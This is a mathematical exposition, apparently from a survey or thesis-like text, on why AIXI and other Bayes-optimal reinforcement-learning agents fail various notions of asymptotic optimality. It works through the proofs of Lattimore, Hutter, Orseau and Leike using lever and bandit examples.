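Hutter's corollary concerns an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes. Hutter notes in his overview that this approach yields a different agent for each class, whereas AIXI is meant to be one agent for all of them. AIXI's mixture also contains environments with traps, which can deter it from exploring even when the true environment has no traps.

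For example, the lever agent with the dogmatic prior never tries B under any discount function, because pulling A provides no evidence against the threatened punishment. If B is good, an agent with a growing horizon that considered only the two original environments would have found that out by some finite step.

Some recent papers still overlook this distinction. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) calls AIXI "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising" without naming a class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) first credits AIXI with self-optimization as a property of Bayesian agents in general, then withdraws the claim because a bad universal prior can keep the agent from ever acting optimally. A bad prior can do this, but a better one would not make AIXI self-optimizing, because no policy is self-optimizing in AIXI's class. A similar problem affects Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict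 the values of its own actions. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the attempted proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal in the long run rests on unjustified assumptions. The paper proposes making the agent take a random action every so often and settling for a value within a fixed margin of the optimum.

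## Strong and weak asymptotic optimality and their limits

A self-optimizing policy must do well even after histories it would never produce. No policy can do this in the two-lever class with $\gamma=0.9$, because a history of a hundred pulls of A doesn't show which lever is better. But a policy that pulls B at the first step never produces such a history. From step 2 on, it pulls the better lever and its value is optimal.

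The notions of asymptotic optimality that Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011 take only the policy's own history into account. For a policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, let

$$g_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

be the gap at step $t$, where $\pi$ and $\mu$ together generate the history $h_{<t}$. Both values look ahead from the same history, so past mistakes do not count, not even one that has led into a trap.

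### Four ways for the gap to close

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if the gap goes to zero in every environment of the class. The gap may be random, and a random quantity can go to zero in several senses. Leike distinguishes four:

| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong | $g_t\to0$ with probability one |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[g_t]\to0$ |
| In probability | for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that $g_t>\varepsilon$ goes to 0 |
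| Weak | $\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}g_k\to0$ with probability one |

Strong optimality implies the other three. Optimality in mean and in probability are equivalent because the gap $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The gap's expectation is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the probability that it exceeds $\varepsilon$, and that probability is at most $\mathbb{E}[g_t]/\varepsilon$. If neither the policy nor the environment is random, both are equivalent to strong optimality.

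Weak optimality is easier to reach than strong. If B is good, a lever agent that has found this out but still pulls A at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is weakly but not strongly optimal. With $\gamma=0.9$, each pull of A loses 0.5 in reward at a weight of 0.1, so the gap is at least 0.05 at each of these steps and does not converge to zero. Because value includes future rewards, each pull also adds 0.045 to the gap one step earlier, 0.0405 two steps earlier, and so on, bringing its total contribution to no more than 0.5. The agent pulls A 19 times in its first million steps, so the gaps over those steps sum to less than 9.5 and average less than 0.00001.

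Lattimore and Hutter admitted that the weak definition looks more arbitrary than the strong one. The average lets the agent make serious errors forever, provided the fraction of time steps they take up tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter believed that an agent needs this freedom to learn the true environment. They could have set a stricter limit, such as requiring the number of errors in $n$ steps to grow more slowly than $\log n$, which would exclude the agent that returns to A at every power of two. They chose the weakest condition of this form that still seemed meaningful.

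Optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality either. Suppose an agent tosses a biased coin at each step $2^n$ and, with probability $1/n$, pulls the worse lever until step $2^{n+1}$. The chance that it is in such a phase goes to zero, so it is optimal in mean. But the sum of $1/n$ is infinite, so with probability one there are infinitely many such phases. By the end of each, the agent has pulled the worse lever in at least half its steps, so its average gap returns to about 0.25 or more infinitely often.

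Weak asymptotic optimality is easily confused with asymptotic optimality in mean. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, credit an agent based on Thompson sampling with weak optimality. Such an agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the agent is optimal in mean, and Leike left open whether it is also weakly optimal.

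### Success no longer carries over to Bayes-optimal policies

By Hutter's theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing in every class where some policy is, but no corresponding theorem holds for asymptotic optimality. In the two-lever class, a policy that tries B once and then keeps the better lever is strongly asymptotically optimal. The Bayes-optimal agent with a prior weight of 0.05 on "B good" never tries B, so it fails all four versions of asymptotic optimality.

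Lattimore and Hutter also considered a weak version of self-optimization, in which the average gap must go to zero on every history. If some policy met this condition, the Bayes-optimal policy would too. But the weakly optimal policy they constructed does not meet it and cannot be changed to do so, because it learns only if it chooses its own actions.

Their Theorem 8 therefore covers deterministic policies in general, not just Bayesian ones. Its three parts concern the class of all deterministic computable environments. AIXI's class contains all of these, so a policy that fails in the smaller class also fails in AIXI's.

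### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

By part 1 of the theorem, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in this class if the discount function is computable. The proof starts from an environment $\mu$ with two actions, "up", which always gives reward 1/2, and "down", which always gives reward 0. This is the two-lever example with a bad lever B, with the levers renamed.

Let $n_t$ be the smallest number of steps, starting with step $t$, that carry more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. For $\gamma=0.9$ this is always three steps, since $1-0.9^3$ is about 0.27. If a policy $\pi$ plays down for $n_t$ steps from step $t$, its value at step $t$ is at most $\frac12\cdot\frac34=\frac38$, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value. If $\pi$ is strongly optimal in $\mu$, this can happen only finitely often, so from some step $T$ on, $\pi$ never starts such a run.

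A second environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ before step $T$. From $T$ on, up still gives a reward of 1/2, and down still gives 0 until the agent completes a run of $n_t$ downs that began at some step $t\ge T$. The last down of that run gives a reward of 1, and so does every down after it.

The policy $\pi$ never completes a run of this kind. It sees the same rewards in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, acts in the same way and has a value of at most 1/2. An agent that plays down forever from step $t\geq T$ gets 0 for at most $n_t-1$ steps, which carry no more than a quarter of the weight, and 1 at every later step. Hence

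$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\ge\frac34-\frac12=\frac14\qquad\text{for all }t\ge T.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the agent loses two steps of reward and has a value of 0.81, so the gap is at least 0.31.

The proof gives slightly more than the theorem states, because the gap is at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ on, so its average does not go to zero either. A deterministic policy that is strongly optimal in $\mu$ is therefore not even weakly optimal in $\nu$. To be strongly optimal in $\mu$, the policy has to stop making long runs of down, and after that it cannot detect that such a run has become worthwhile.

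The environment $\nu$ depends on $\pi$ only through the number $T$, which a program can store, so $\nu$ can be computable even if $\pi$ is not. The program also has to calculate the lengths $n_t$, so the theorem requires a computable discount function. Lattimore and Hutter thought it likely that some non-computable discount functions permit strongly optimal policies, but expected them to be pathological. All the usual discount functions are computable. Hutter had suggested one that is not, $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$.

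### No computable policy is weakly optimal

Part 2 concerns policies that a program can carry out. For any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, let the environment run the program for $\pi$ and pay 1 whenever the agent does something else:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a_t\ne\pi(h_{<t}),\\0&\text{if }a_t=\pi(h_{<t}).\end{cases}$$

The optimal value is 1 after every history and the value of $\pi$ is 0, so the gap is 1 at every step and its average is also 1. This argument works for any discount function, but not for a non-computable policy such as AIXI, because the environment would have to compute the policy, which no program can do.

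Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random bits could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment rules out every policy whose action probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. Suppose there are two actions, up and down. At each step, the environment calculates, to within 0.005, the probability that the policy chooses up. It gives a reward of 1 for up if the result is at most 0.5 and for down otherwise, and the other action gets 0. The policy takes the rewarded action with a probability of at most 0.505, whereas an informed agent takes it every time. The policy's expected reward is therefore at least 0.495 lower than the informed agent's at every step, so the policy is not optimal in mean either.

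How much this matters in practice depends on which environments one expects. The environment that defeats $\pi$ contains a program for $\pi$ and is about as complex as $\pi$. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial in this way, but that an environment which is itself a learning agent could start an arms race in complexity. Restricting the class of environments can also make their weakly optimal policy computable, given random bits. This works if a program can list all the environments in the class and run each of them, as it can for finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

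### When the horizon grows in proportion to age

Part 3 uses the discount function $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, which places half of the weight remaining at step $t$ on steps $t$ to $2t-1$. With this discounting, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal in the class.

The proof resembles that of Part 1, but exploring now loses less reward per step. In the environment $\mu$, up gives reward 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ plays down for $t$ steps in a row, from step $t$ to step $2t-1$. At any step $s$ in the first half of the run, the rest of the run has a share $1-s/(2t)$ of the remaining weight, which is at least 1/4. The gap at these steps is therefore at least $\frac14\cdot\frac14=\frac1{16}$. These steps are a quarter of all steps up to the end of the run, so the average gap by then is at least 1/64. If $\pi$ made infinitely many such runs, its average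 gap would not go to zero. A policy that is weakly optimal in $\mu$ must therefore stop making them after some step $T$.

In the environment $\nu$, the rewards are the same until the agent makes a run of $t$ downs starting at some step $t\ge T$. After that run, down pays 1. (The printed definition of $\nu$ has "down" in one place where the proof requires "up".) The policy $\pi$ never makes such a run, so its value stays at or below 1/2. An agent that plays down from step $t$ onwards gets 1/4 for half of the weight and 1 for the other half:

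$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\ge\Big(\frac12\cdot\frac14+\frac12\cdot1\Big)-\frac12=\frac18\qquad\text{for all }t\ge T.$$

The same argument does not work for geometric discounting. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the reward comes only after a run of 50 unrewarded steps of down. Only about 0.5 per cent of the weight is left when the run ends, so even an informed agent would prefer to play up, and the agent loses nothing by not making the run. Only runs of roughly the effective horizon or less matter, and that horizon is constant. An agent can make runs of slowly increasing length at ever rarer intervals, so that the share of its time they take up goes to zero.

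Leike describes the general requirement behind both cases, which is that the agent must explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon. If the horizon is proportional to the agent's age, each exploration takes up a fixed share of its life so far. Leike reports that Lattimore later extended Part 3 by proving that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of computable environments if, for some $\varepsilon$, the horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ does not become negligible relative to $t$. This condition holds for all power discounting, $\gamma_t=t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$.

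### Two opposite effects of a growing horizon

Hutter's proof that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing in ergodic Markov decision processes requires a growing horizon, which a discount function such as $1/(k(k+1))$ provides. In the general class of environments, that same function makes weak asymptotic optimality impossible for deterministic policies.

The two results differ in how much exploration the environment can require. In an ergodic process, that amount does not depend on the agent's age, so exploration takes up a smaller share of the horizon as the horizon grows. In the class of all computable environments, the run of actions needed to unlock the reward can get longer as the horizon grows. A more patient agent then has more to gain from long experiments, but it also needs longer ones to be sure that it is not missing a reward.

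A horizon can, however, grow without keeping pace with the agent's age. Leike uses the discount function $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which he calls subgeometric. The table gives the number of steps that carry 90 per cent of the remaining weight:

| Discount function | At step 100 | At step 10,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^t$ | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | 52 | 466 | 4,611 |
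| $1/(t(t+1))$ | 900 | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |

In the middle row, the horizon grows without limit but shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age, from about half to less than 0.5%. The ratio $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ goes to 1, as Hutter's theorem on ergodic processes requires, and Lattimore's theorem does not rule out weak optimality. The two requirements on the horizon are therefore compatible, though neither geometric nor power discounting meets both.

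Legg and Hutter bounded the total reward instead of discounting it. Lattimore and Hutter noted that all three negative results still hold in that setting, but their existence result for weak optimality no longer does.

### Why "no agent" was too broad

The abstract of the 2011 paper states that no agent can be strongly optimal. The proof covers only deterministic policies, because the paper defines a policy as a function that maps each history to a single action. Leike later stressed that this restriction applies to both Part 1 and the theorem that extends Part 3.

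A randomized policy can explore forever without a lasting loss of value. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of two slot machines that pay 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3. An agent is strongly optimal there if its probability of choosing the better machine goes to one. An agent that chooses the worse machine with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ meets this condition. It chooses the worse machine about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and with probability one it does so infinitely often.

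If a deterministic policy is about to play down three times, its value is lower as soon as the run begins, because that value already includes all three steps. If a policy instead decides each step by a new random draw, its value includes a future down only in proportion to its probability, so the argument of Part 1 does not apply.

For $\gamma=0.9$, the following policy is strongly optimal in both environments. At step $t$ it plays down with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently each time, until down gives reward 1, and from then on it always plays down. In $\mu$ its gap is at most $\frac12t^{-1/3}$, which is 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000. Three downs in a row have probability about $1/t$, and these probabilities have an infinite sum, so the policy makes infinitely many such runs with probability one. In $\nu$ it therefore finds the reward eventually, whatever $T$ is. Playing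 down with probability $1/t$ would be too rare, because three in a row would then have probability about $t^{-3}$ and would occur only finitely many times.

The new draws are essential. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy also uses random numbers, but draws them all in advance. Once they are fixed, the policy is deterministic, and Part 1 applies to it.

The argument of Part 3 also fails for randomized policies, although each run there is as long as the agent's previous life. The agent can divide the steps from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}-1$ into $m$ blocks of nearly equal length and decide at the start of each block, with probability $1/m$, to play down throughout it. The current block carries at most about $1/m$ of the remaining weight, and the later blocks on which the agent plays down are expected to carry at most another $1/m$. Playing down loses 1/4 per step in $\mu$, so the gap is at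 most about $1/(2m)$. The agent plays down in all $m$ blocks with probability $m^{-m}$. If it keeps the same $m$ for $m^m$ doublings of its age and then increases $m$ by one, the gap goes to zero, and with probability one the agent still makes infinitely many complete runs. In $\nu$, once a run has unlocked the reward, the agent plays down forever. The policy is therefore strongly optimal in this pair of environments too, but it is impractical because the stage with $m=10$ lasts for ten billion doublings.

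These examples refute the proofs for random policies, but they do not provide a policy that succeeds in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2020 that exploration on a fixed schedule can miss events that are rare enough. For example, the action *down* might pay 0 until the agent plays it at step 4, 16, 256, 65,536 or a later step in this sequence, where each number is the square of the one before, and pay 1 from then on. An agent that explores with probability $1/\log_2 t$ would make infinitely many exploratory runs of any fixed length, but its probabilities of exploring at these steps are only 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. It has about a 29 per cent chance of missing all of them, in which case it has a gap of about 0.4 at each of them when $\gamma=0.9$.

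Cohen and colleagues' 2019 agent explores more when it expects to learn more, and it is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. That condition excludes the discount function $1/(k(k+1))$. Thompson sampling is still optimal in mean for this function, because Leike's proof places no condition on the horizon. Neither result determines whether a random policy can be weakly optimal with this discounting.

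## Why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal

Hutter conjectured in 2005 that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The conjecture was reasonable because AIXI learns the value of its own policy.

### What AIXI learns about its own policy

For every environment $\mu$ in the class and every policy $\pi$,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

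with probability one, if $\pi$ and $\mu$ together generate the history. This is on-policy value convergence. An agent that follows $\pi$ and forecasts with the mixture $\xi$ ends up with a correct estimate of how much reward $\pi$ will bring. Theorem 5.36 of Hutter's 2005 book is a weaker version, in which the difference goes to zero in mean. Leike proved convergence with probability one and extended it beyond Bayesian mixtures, for example to an agent that trusts only the environment with the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

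The proof is short if $\pi$ and $\mu$ are deterministic. Let $e_1,e_2,\dots$ be the percepts that they produce. The probability $\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$ that the mixture gave to these percepts cannot rise as the history gets longer. It also cannot fall below $w_\mu$, because $\mu$ predicts every percept with certainty and so contributes its full weight. It therefore converges to some limit $L\ge w_\mu$. After the history $h_{<t}$, the mixture gives a probability of $L/\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$ to the event that all future percepts are the ones that $\mu$ will in fact produce. Since values lie between 0 and 1,

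$$\big|V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\big|\le1-\frac{L}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}\to0.$$

The same reasoning limits the number of surprises. Each time the mixture gives the true next percept a probability below one half, the probability of the whole history falls by more than half. If $\mu$ starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$, this can happen at most 20 times, even in an infinite lifetime.

For stochastic environments, Leike uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The mixture gives every event at least $w_\mu$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Under that condition, the largest difference between the probabilities that the mixture and $\mu$ assign to the same future event, called the total variation distance, goes to zero. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so a policy's values under the mixture and under $\mu$ cannot differ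 by more than this distance.

### The actions that AIXI does not take

Both terms of the difference use the same policy $\pi$. The theorem compares two forecasts of what will happen if the agent keeps following $\pi$, and the evidence for those forecasts comes from following $\pi$. Forecasts for any other policy may stay wrong forever.

The lever agent with a weight of 0.05 for "B good" and $\gamma=0.9$ is an example. It always pulls A. If B is in fact good, its estimates at every step compare with the true values as follows:

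| Policy from now on | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try B once, then keep the better lever | 0.4775 | 1 |
| Always pull B | 0.05 | 1 |

The estimate for the agent's own policy is exact from the first step. The other two estimates are too low by 0.5225 and 0.95, and they never improve because the agent never tests them. The gap to the optimal value and the average of that gap both stay at 0.5.

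With a weight of 0.2, the agent would succeed in both environments. So one could still defend Hutter's conjecture by arguing that AIXI would explore enough if its prior were less pessimistic.

### Orseau's refutation

Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can be suboptimal. He generalised the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior, meaning one whose weights the agent fixes in advance and changes only by Bayes' rule. Leike's thesis gives a compact version of the proof, using on-policy value convergence to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

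An environment $\mu$ has two actions, *stay* and *search*. Staying gives reward 1/2 and leaves the agent where it is. Searching at step $t$ sends the agent on a detour of $H_t(1/t)$ steps with reward 0 each, then returns it to where it started. By the end of the detour, at most a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight remaining at step $t$ is left. With $\gamma=0.9$, the detour takes 44 steps if it begins at step 100 and 88 if it begins at step 10,000. Searching never finds anything in $\mu$, so the optimal policy is to stay forever, with a value of 1/2.

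Suppose that AIXI searches infinitely often in $\mu$. Whenever it sets out at a step $t$, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$. By on-policy value convergence, the value that AIXI itself expects at these steps must then go to zero too. But AIXI could also decide to stay forever, which is worth 1/2 if $\mu$ is the true environment. Since $\mu$ has predicted every percept with certainty, its weight has not fallen below its starting value $w_\mu$. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected value, so

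$$V_\xi^*(h_{<t})\ge w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\cdot\tfrac12\ge\frac{w_\mu}{2}.$$

An expectation that never falls below $w_\mu/2$ cannot go to zero. AIXI therefore searches only finitely often. (For the lower bound, the printed proof refers to the inequality for optimal values, which is an upper bound. The correct reason is the linearity of value, applied to the policy of staying forever.)

This crude bound is sufficient because the detour is long. If AIXI lost only one step of reward by searching, the value of its policy at that step would be about 0.45 for $\gamma=0.9$, and a lower bound of $w_\mu/2$ would not contradict that value.

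One can also bound the number of searches. When AIXI begins a search at step $t$, it expects a value of at least $w_\mu/2$, although an uneventful search would yield at most $1/t$. It must therefore assign a probability of at least $w_\mu/2-1/t$ to something else happening. Each uneventful search reduces the history's probability under the mixture by at least that fraction, and this probability cannot fall below $w_\mu$. For $w_\mu=0.05$, each search from step 80 onwards reduces it by at least 1.25 per cent, so there can be at most 238 of them. For an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the corresponding limit is about 58 million.

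Now let $t_0$ be a step by which AIXI has returned from its last search. Define a second environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\mu$ before $t_0$, but in which a search at $t_0$ or later brings a reward of 1 at that step and forever after. In $\nu$ AIXI sees the same percepts as in $\mu$, so it takes the same actions. It stays, and receives 1/2 at every step from $t_0$ on, when it could receive 1:

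$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^{\pi^*_\xi}(h_{<t})=\frac12\qquad\text{for all }t\ge t_0.$$

The average of this gap also goes to 1/2, so AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, and it does not satisfy the other three versions of asymptotic optimality either. According to Leike, Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring more is not worthwhile.

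### What the proof assumes

The discount function must be computable, because a program for $\mu$ has to compute the length of each detour. The argument holds whether the horizon is constant or growing. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, for which the horizon grows, a search that begins at step 100 leads to a detour of 9,900 steps.

The proof's only requirement on the prior weights is that $\mu$'s be positive, and a universal prior gives every environment in the class a positive weight. As in Lattimore and Hutter's proofs, $\nu$ is computable even though the policy is not. Because both $\mu$ and $\nu$ are deterministic, AIXI fails even in the class of deterministic computable environments, as Lattimore and Hutter point out in a footnote.

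Choosing actions at random does not make AIXI asymptotically optimal either. A Bayes-optimal policy can randomise only between actions that tie for the highest expected value, and the limit on the number of searches holds however the agent breaks ties. The probability that such an agent has finished searching by time $t_0$ is therefore arbitrarily close to 1 if $t_0$ is late enough.

In the heaven-and-hell example, Hutter could reply that no policy solves the task. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, no deterministic policy succeeds here either. Under geometric discounting that reply fails, because Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy succeeds where AIXI does not.

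### Every universal prior, or only bad ones?

Later accounts disagree about how general the failure is. Lattimore and Hutter report that no Bayesian agent with a static prior can be weakly asymptotically optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the weaker claim that AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour under some bad universal priors, citing Orseau and the work on the dogmatic prior.

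Lattimore and Hutter are right, because the proof does not depend on the prior being a bad one. Orseau's abstract contains the phrase "any static prior distribution", and Leike's version of the theorem covers every Bayes-optimal policy for every class that contains the computable environments.

For any given prior, Orseau finds an environment in which the agent with that prior fails. Leike and Hutter prove the weaker claim that AIXI fails under some priors. They start from a policy and construct a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI stick to it, so AIXI can fail even in an environment as simple as the two levers. A better prior fixes the failure with the levers but not the one Orseau found, because for the better prior there is another environment, with a different $t_0$, in which AIXI again stops exploring too early.

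Orseau's environment $\nu$ changes its behaviour at a particular moment, and constructing it requires knowing when AIXI will have stopped searching. His theorem therefore does not settle whether AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem or every ergodic Markov decision process. Leike and Hutter consider these narrower classes and conclude that AIXI cannot be shown to succeed in them without further assumptions about the reference machine.

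### A lever that may improve later

The two-lever class is too small to show why every prior fails, since any agent with a weight above 1/11 for "B good" succeeds in it. A slightly larger class is enough. Suppose B either gives reward 0 forever, or gives 0 before some step $T$ and 1 from step $T$ on, where $T$ is any positive integer. Give "0 forever" a weight of 1/2 and a change at step $T$ a weight of $2^{-(T+1)}$. An agent with this prior isn't pessimistic about B, since it assigns probability 1/2 to B eventually being the better lever.

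With $\gamma=0.9$, one can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy by working backwards. The agent pulls A at step 1, because B's chances improve enough by step 2 to make waiting worthwhile. It tries B at step 2. If B gives no reward, it goes back to A for three steps and tries B again at step 6. If B again gives no reward, the agent never returns to it, because the probability that B will ever give one has dropped to 1/65, and below 1/11 no further trial is worthwhile, now or later. If B starts to give rewards at step 7 or later, the agent will not find out, and its value is 0.5 below the optimum from that step on.

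A different prior changes only when the agent last tries B. Let $w_0$ be the prior weight of "0 forever". The weights of all possible changes have a finite sum, so the total weight of changes after step $s$ goes to zero as $s$ grows. Once that total is less than a tenth of $w_0$, the agent never pulls B again after an unrewarded pull at step $s$. If $w_0$ is one in a million, the agent keeps trying B for longer, but it still eventually stops. The argument does not apply if $w_0=0$, but a universal prior must give "0 forever" a positive weight.

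Patience does help in this class. Under the discount weights $1/(t(t+1))$, a trial at step $t$ takes up only a share $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight. As the agent waits, this share goes to zero and the probability that B has changed since the last trial rises. Another trial therefore always becomes worthwhile eventually, and the agent never abandons B for good. Patience doesn't help in Orseau's problem, as Leike sets it up, because the detours are so long that a search uses up nearly all of the remaining weight, however patient the agent is.

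### Why it can be rational to stop

After its second failure, the lever agent has good reason not to try B again. Another trial would lose 0.05 with a probability of at least 64/65 and otherwise gain at most 0.5, an average loss of at least 0.04. The environments in which this agent goes wrong, those with a change at step 7 or later, had a combined prior weight of only 1/128.

Bayes-optimality multiplies the loss in each environment by the environment's weight, so a large loss in an improbable environment may count for little. Asymptotic optimality uses no weights, so an agent fails if the gap between its value and the optimal value persists in even one environment, including one to which it assigns a probability of one in a billion. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep giving up reward for trials that it expects to be useless.

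In the abstract of the extended version of his paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau calls AIXI's behaviour suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one", and takes the result as a sign of how difficult universal reinforcement learning is. Cohen and colleagues also thought it reasonable that AIXI may at some point stop exploring because of the risk.

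*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as exploring only where it expects the result to be useful, and naturally stopping once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. This is correct if "sufficiently" means "for the purpose of maximising expected reward", but the certainty need not come from evidence. The lever agent with a weight of 0.05 never explores and has no evidence about B, so its certainty comes entirely from the prior. Leike and Hutter write that the bias of AIXI's prior "is retained indefinitely".

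The result reminded Lattimore and Hutter of examples from 1986 by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, in which a Bayesian statistician collects data forever and still does not arrive at the truth, though they added that the details are very different. In those examples, the prior leads the statistician to misinterpret the data. AIXI interprets its data correctly, as on-policy value convergence shows, but never collects the data it would need.

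### Incomplete learning in bandits

Economists knew of a similar effect long before AIXI. In 1974 Michael Rothschild studied a shop that can charge one of two prices and does not know which is more profitable. He showed that a shop that maximises its expected discounted profit eventually settles on one price, and that with positive probability that price is the less profitable one. This is usually called incomplete learning.

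The lever example can show this too, if B's reward is random. A still gives 0.5, while B gives 1 with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with even odds on the two possibilities. Every reward from B doubles the odds that B is the better lever, and every zero halves them.

When should the agent give up on B? Consider a trial that lasts until the zeros, counted from now, exceed the rewards by one. Relative to A, the agent gains 1/6 per step on average if B is better and loses 1/6 if B is worse. Let $g$ be the expected discount factor at the end of the trial if B is better, counted as 0 if the trial never ends, and let $b$ be the same quantity if B is worse. The trial is worthwhile if

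$$\text{odds}\cdot(1-g)>1-b,\qquad\text{where}\quad g=\gamma\Big(\frac13+\frac23\,g^2\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad b=2g.$$

The equation for $g$ holds because the first pull either ends the trial, with probability 1/3, or leaves the agent two zeros away from the end. $g$ is the smaller of the equation's two solutions. Longer trials need better odds, so the agent abandons B exactly when the odds fall below $(1-b)/(1-g)$. For $\gamma=0.9$, $g$ is about 0.392 and the threshold is about 0.354. Once the agent has seen two more zeros than rewards, the odds are down to 1/4 and it switches to A. It never returns to B, because pulling A gives it no information about B.

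If B is the better lever, the chance that the zeros ever get that far ahead is $(1/2)^2$. The results for three discount rates are these:

| $\gamma$ | Odds below which the agent abandons B | Surplus of zeros needed | Chance of abandoning B if it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.785 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.354 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 5 | 3.1% |

So an agent with a perfectly balanced prior and $\gamma=0.9$ has a one in four chance of giving up the better lever forever because of bad luck at the beginning. From then on, its value is 1/6 below the optimum.

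A more patient agent makes the error less often, and a horizon that grows without limit removes it, since Hutter's result on self-optimizing policies covers bandits. Leike stresses that the horizon must grow without limit, because with a bounded horizon a Bayesian agent can fail even in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In AIXI's class of environments, even a growing horizon is not enough. For every universal prior and every computable discount function, there is a deterministic environment in which AIXI is certain to stop exploring too soon.

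## Agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it eventually stops exploring. An agent that never stops can be asymptotically optimal if its exploration finds every reward worth finding and gives up less and less reward over time. Several agents meet both conditions, but they differ in how they decide when to explore and what to try. These differences determine which version of asymptotic optimality they reach and for which discount functions.

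### Random bursts

Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for the class of deterministic computable environments. It goes through a list of all these environments and takes as its model the first one that agrees with the whole history. Most of the time it acts optimally for this model, but at each step $t$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$. The burst lasts about $\log t$ steps, during which the agent chooses between its two actions by tossing a fair coin.

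Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal with probability one. The proof first shows that the agent changes its model only finitely often and so ends with some model $\nu$. This holds because the agent never returns to an environment that has been inconsistent with the history, and the true environment $\mu$ is always consistent with it.

Suppose that acting optimally for $\nu$ leaves an average gap in $\mu$ that does not go to zero. Steps with a large gap are then so frequent that the probabilities $1/t$ at these steps have an infinite sum, and infinitely many bursts begin at them. A large gap also means that $\nu$'s forecast is wrong for one of two policies, the one optimal in $\mu$ or the one optimal in $\nu$. If the gap is above 0.2 and $\gamma=0.9$, the error shows within 22 steps of following that policy. The coin tosses agree with the policy for 22 steps with probability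 $2^{-22}$, so this eventually happens in one of the infinitely many bursts. The history then contradicts $\nu$, so $\nu$ cannot have been the final model, as was assumed.

(The printed proof considers only the policy that is optimal in $\mu$. The levers show why this is not enough. If B is bad and the model is "B good", the model's forecast for always pulling A is correct, and only pulling B refutes it. The same coin-toss argument covers this case.)

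The remaining step is to show that exploration is rare. The expected number of bursts up to step $t$ is about the natural logarithm of $t$. In a million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts, each lasting roughly 20 steps or less. The fraction of time the agent spends exploring goes to zero as $t$ grows.

The guarantee takes effect extremely slowly. If only one sequence of 22 actions exposes the error, the agent needs about four million bursts on average. Bursts are so rare that the number of steps this takes has about 1.8 million digits.

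Lattimore and Hutter expected the theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than $\log t$. They were less sure about stochastic environments, where a single percept seldom refutes a model. They also believed that adding a similar exploration component to AIXI would make it weakly optimal.

### Exploring while there is something to learn

Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) is an agent of that kind. As Leike describes it, BayesExp alternates between the Bayes-optimal policy and a policy that seeks information. The information gained from new percepts $h'$ after a history $h$ is the change in the weights of the environments, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

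$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid hh')\,\ln\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}.$$

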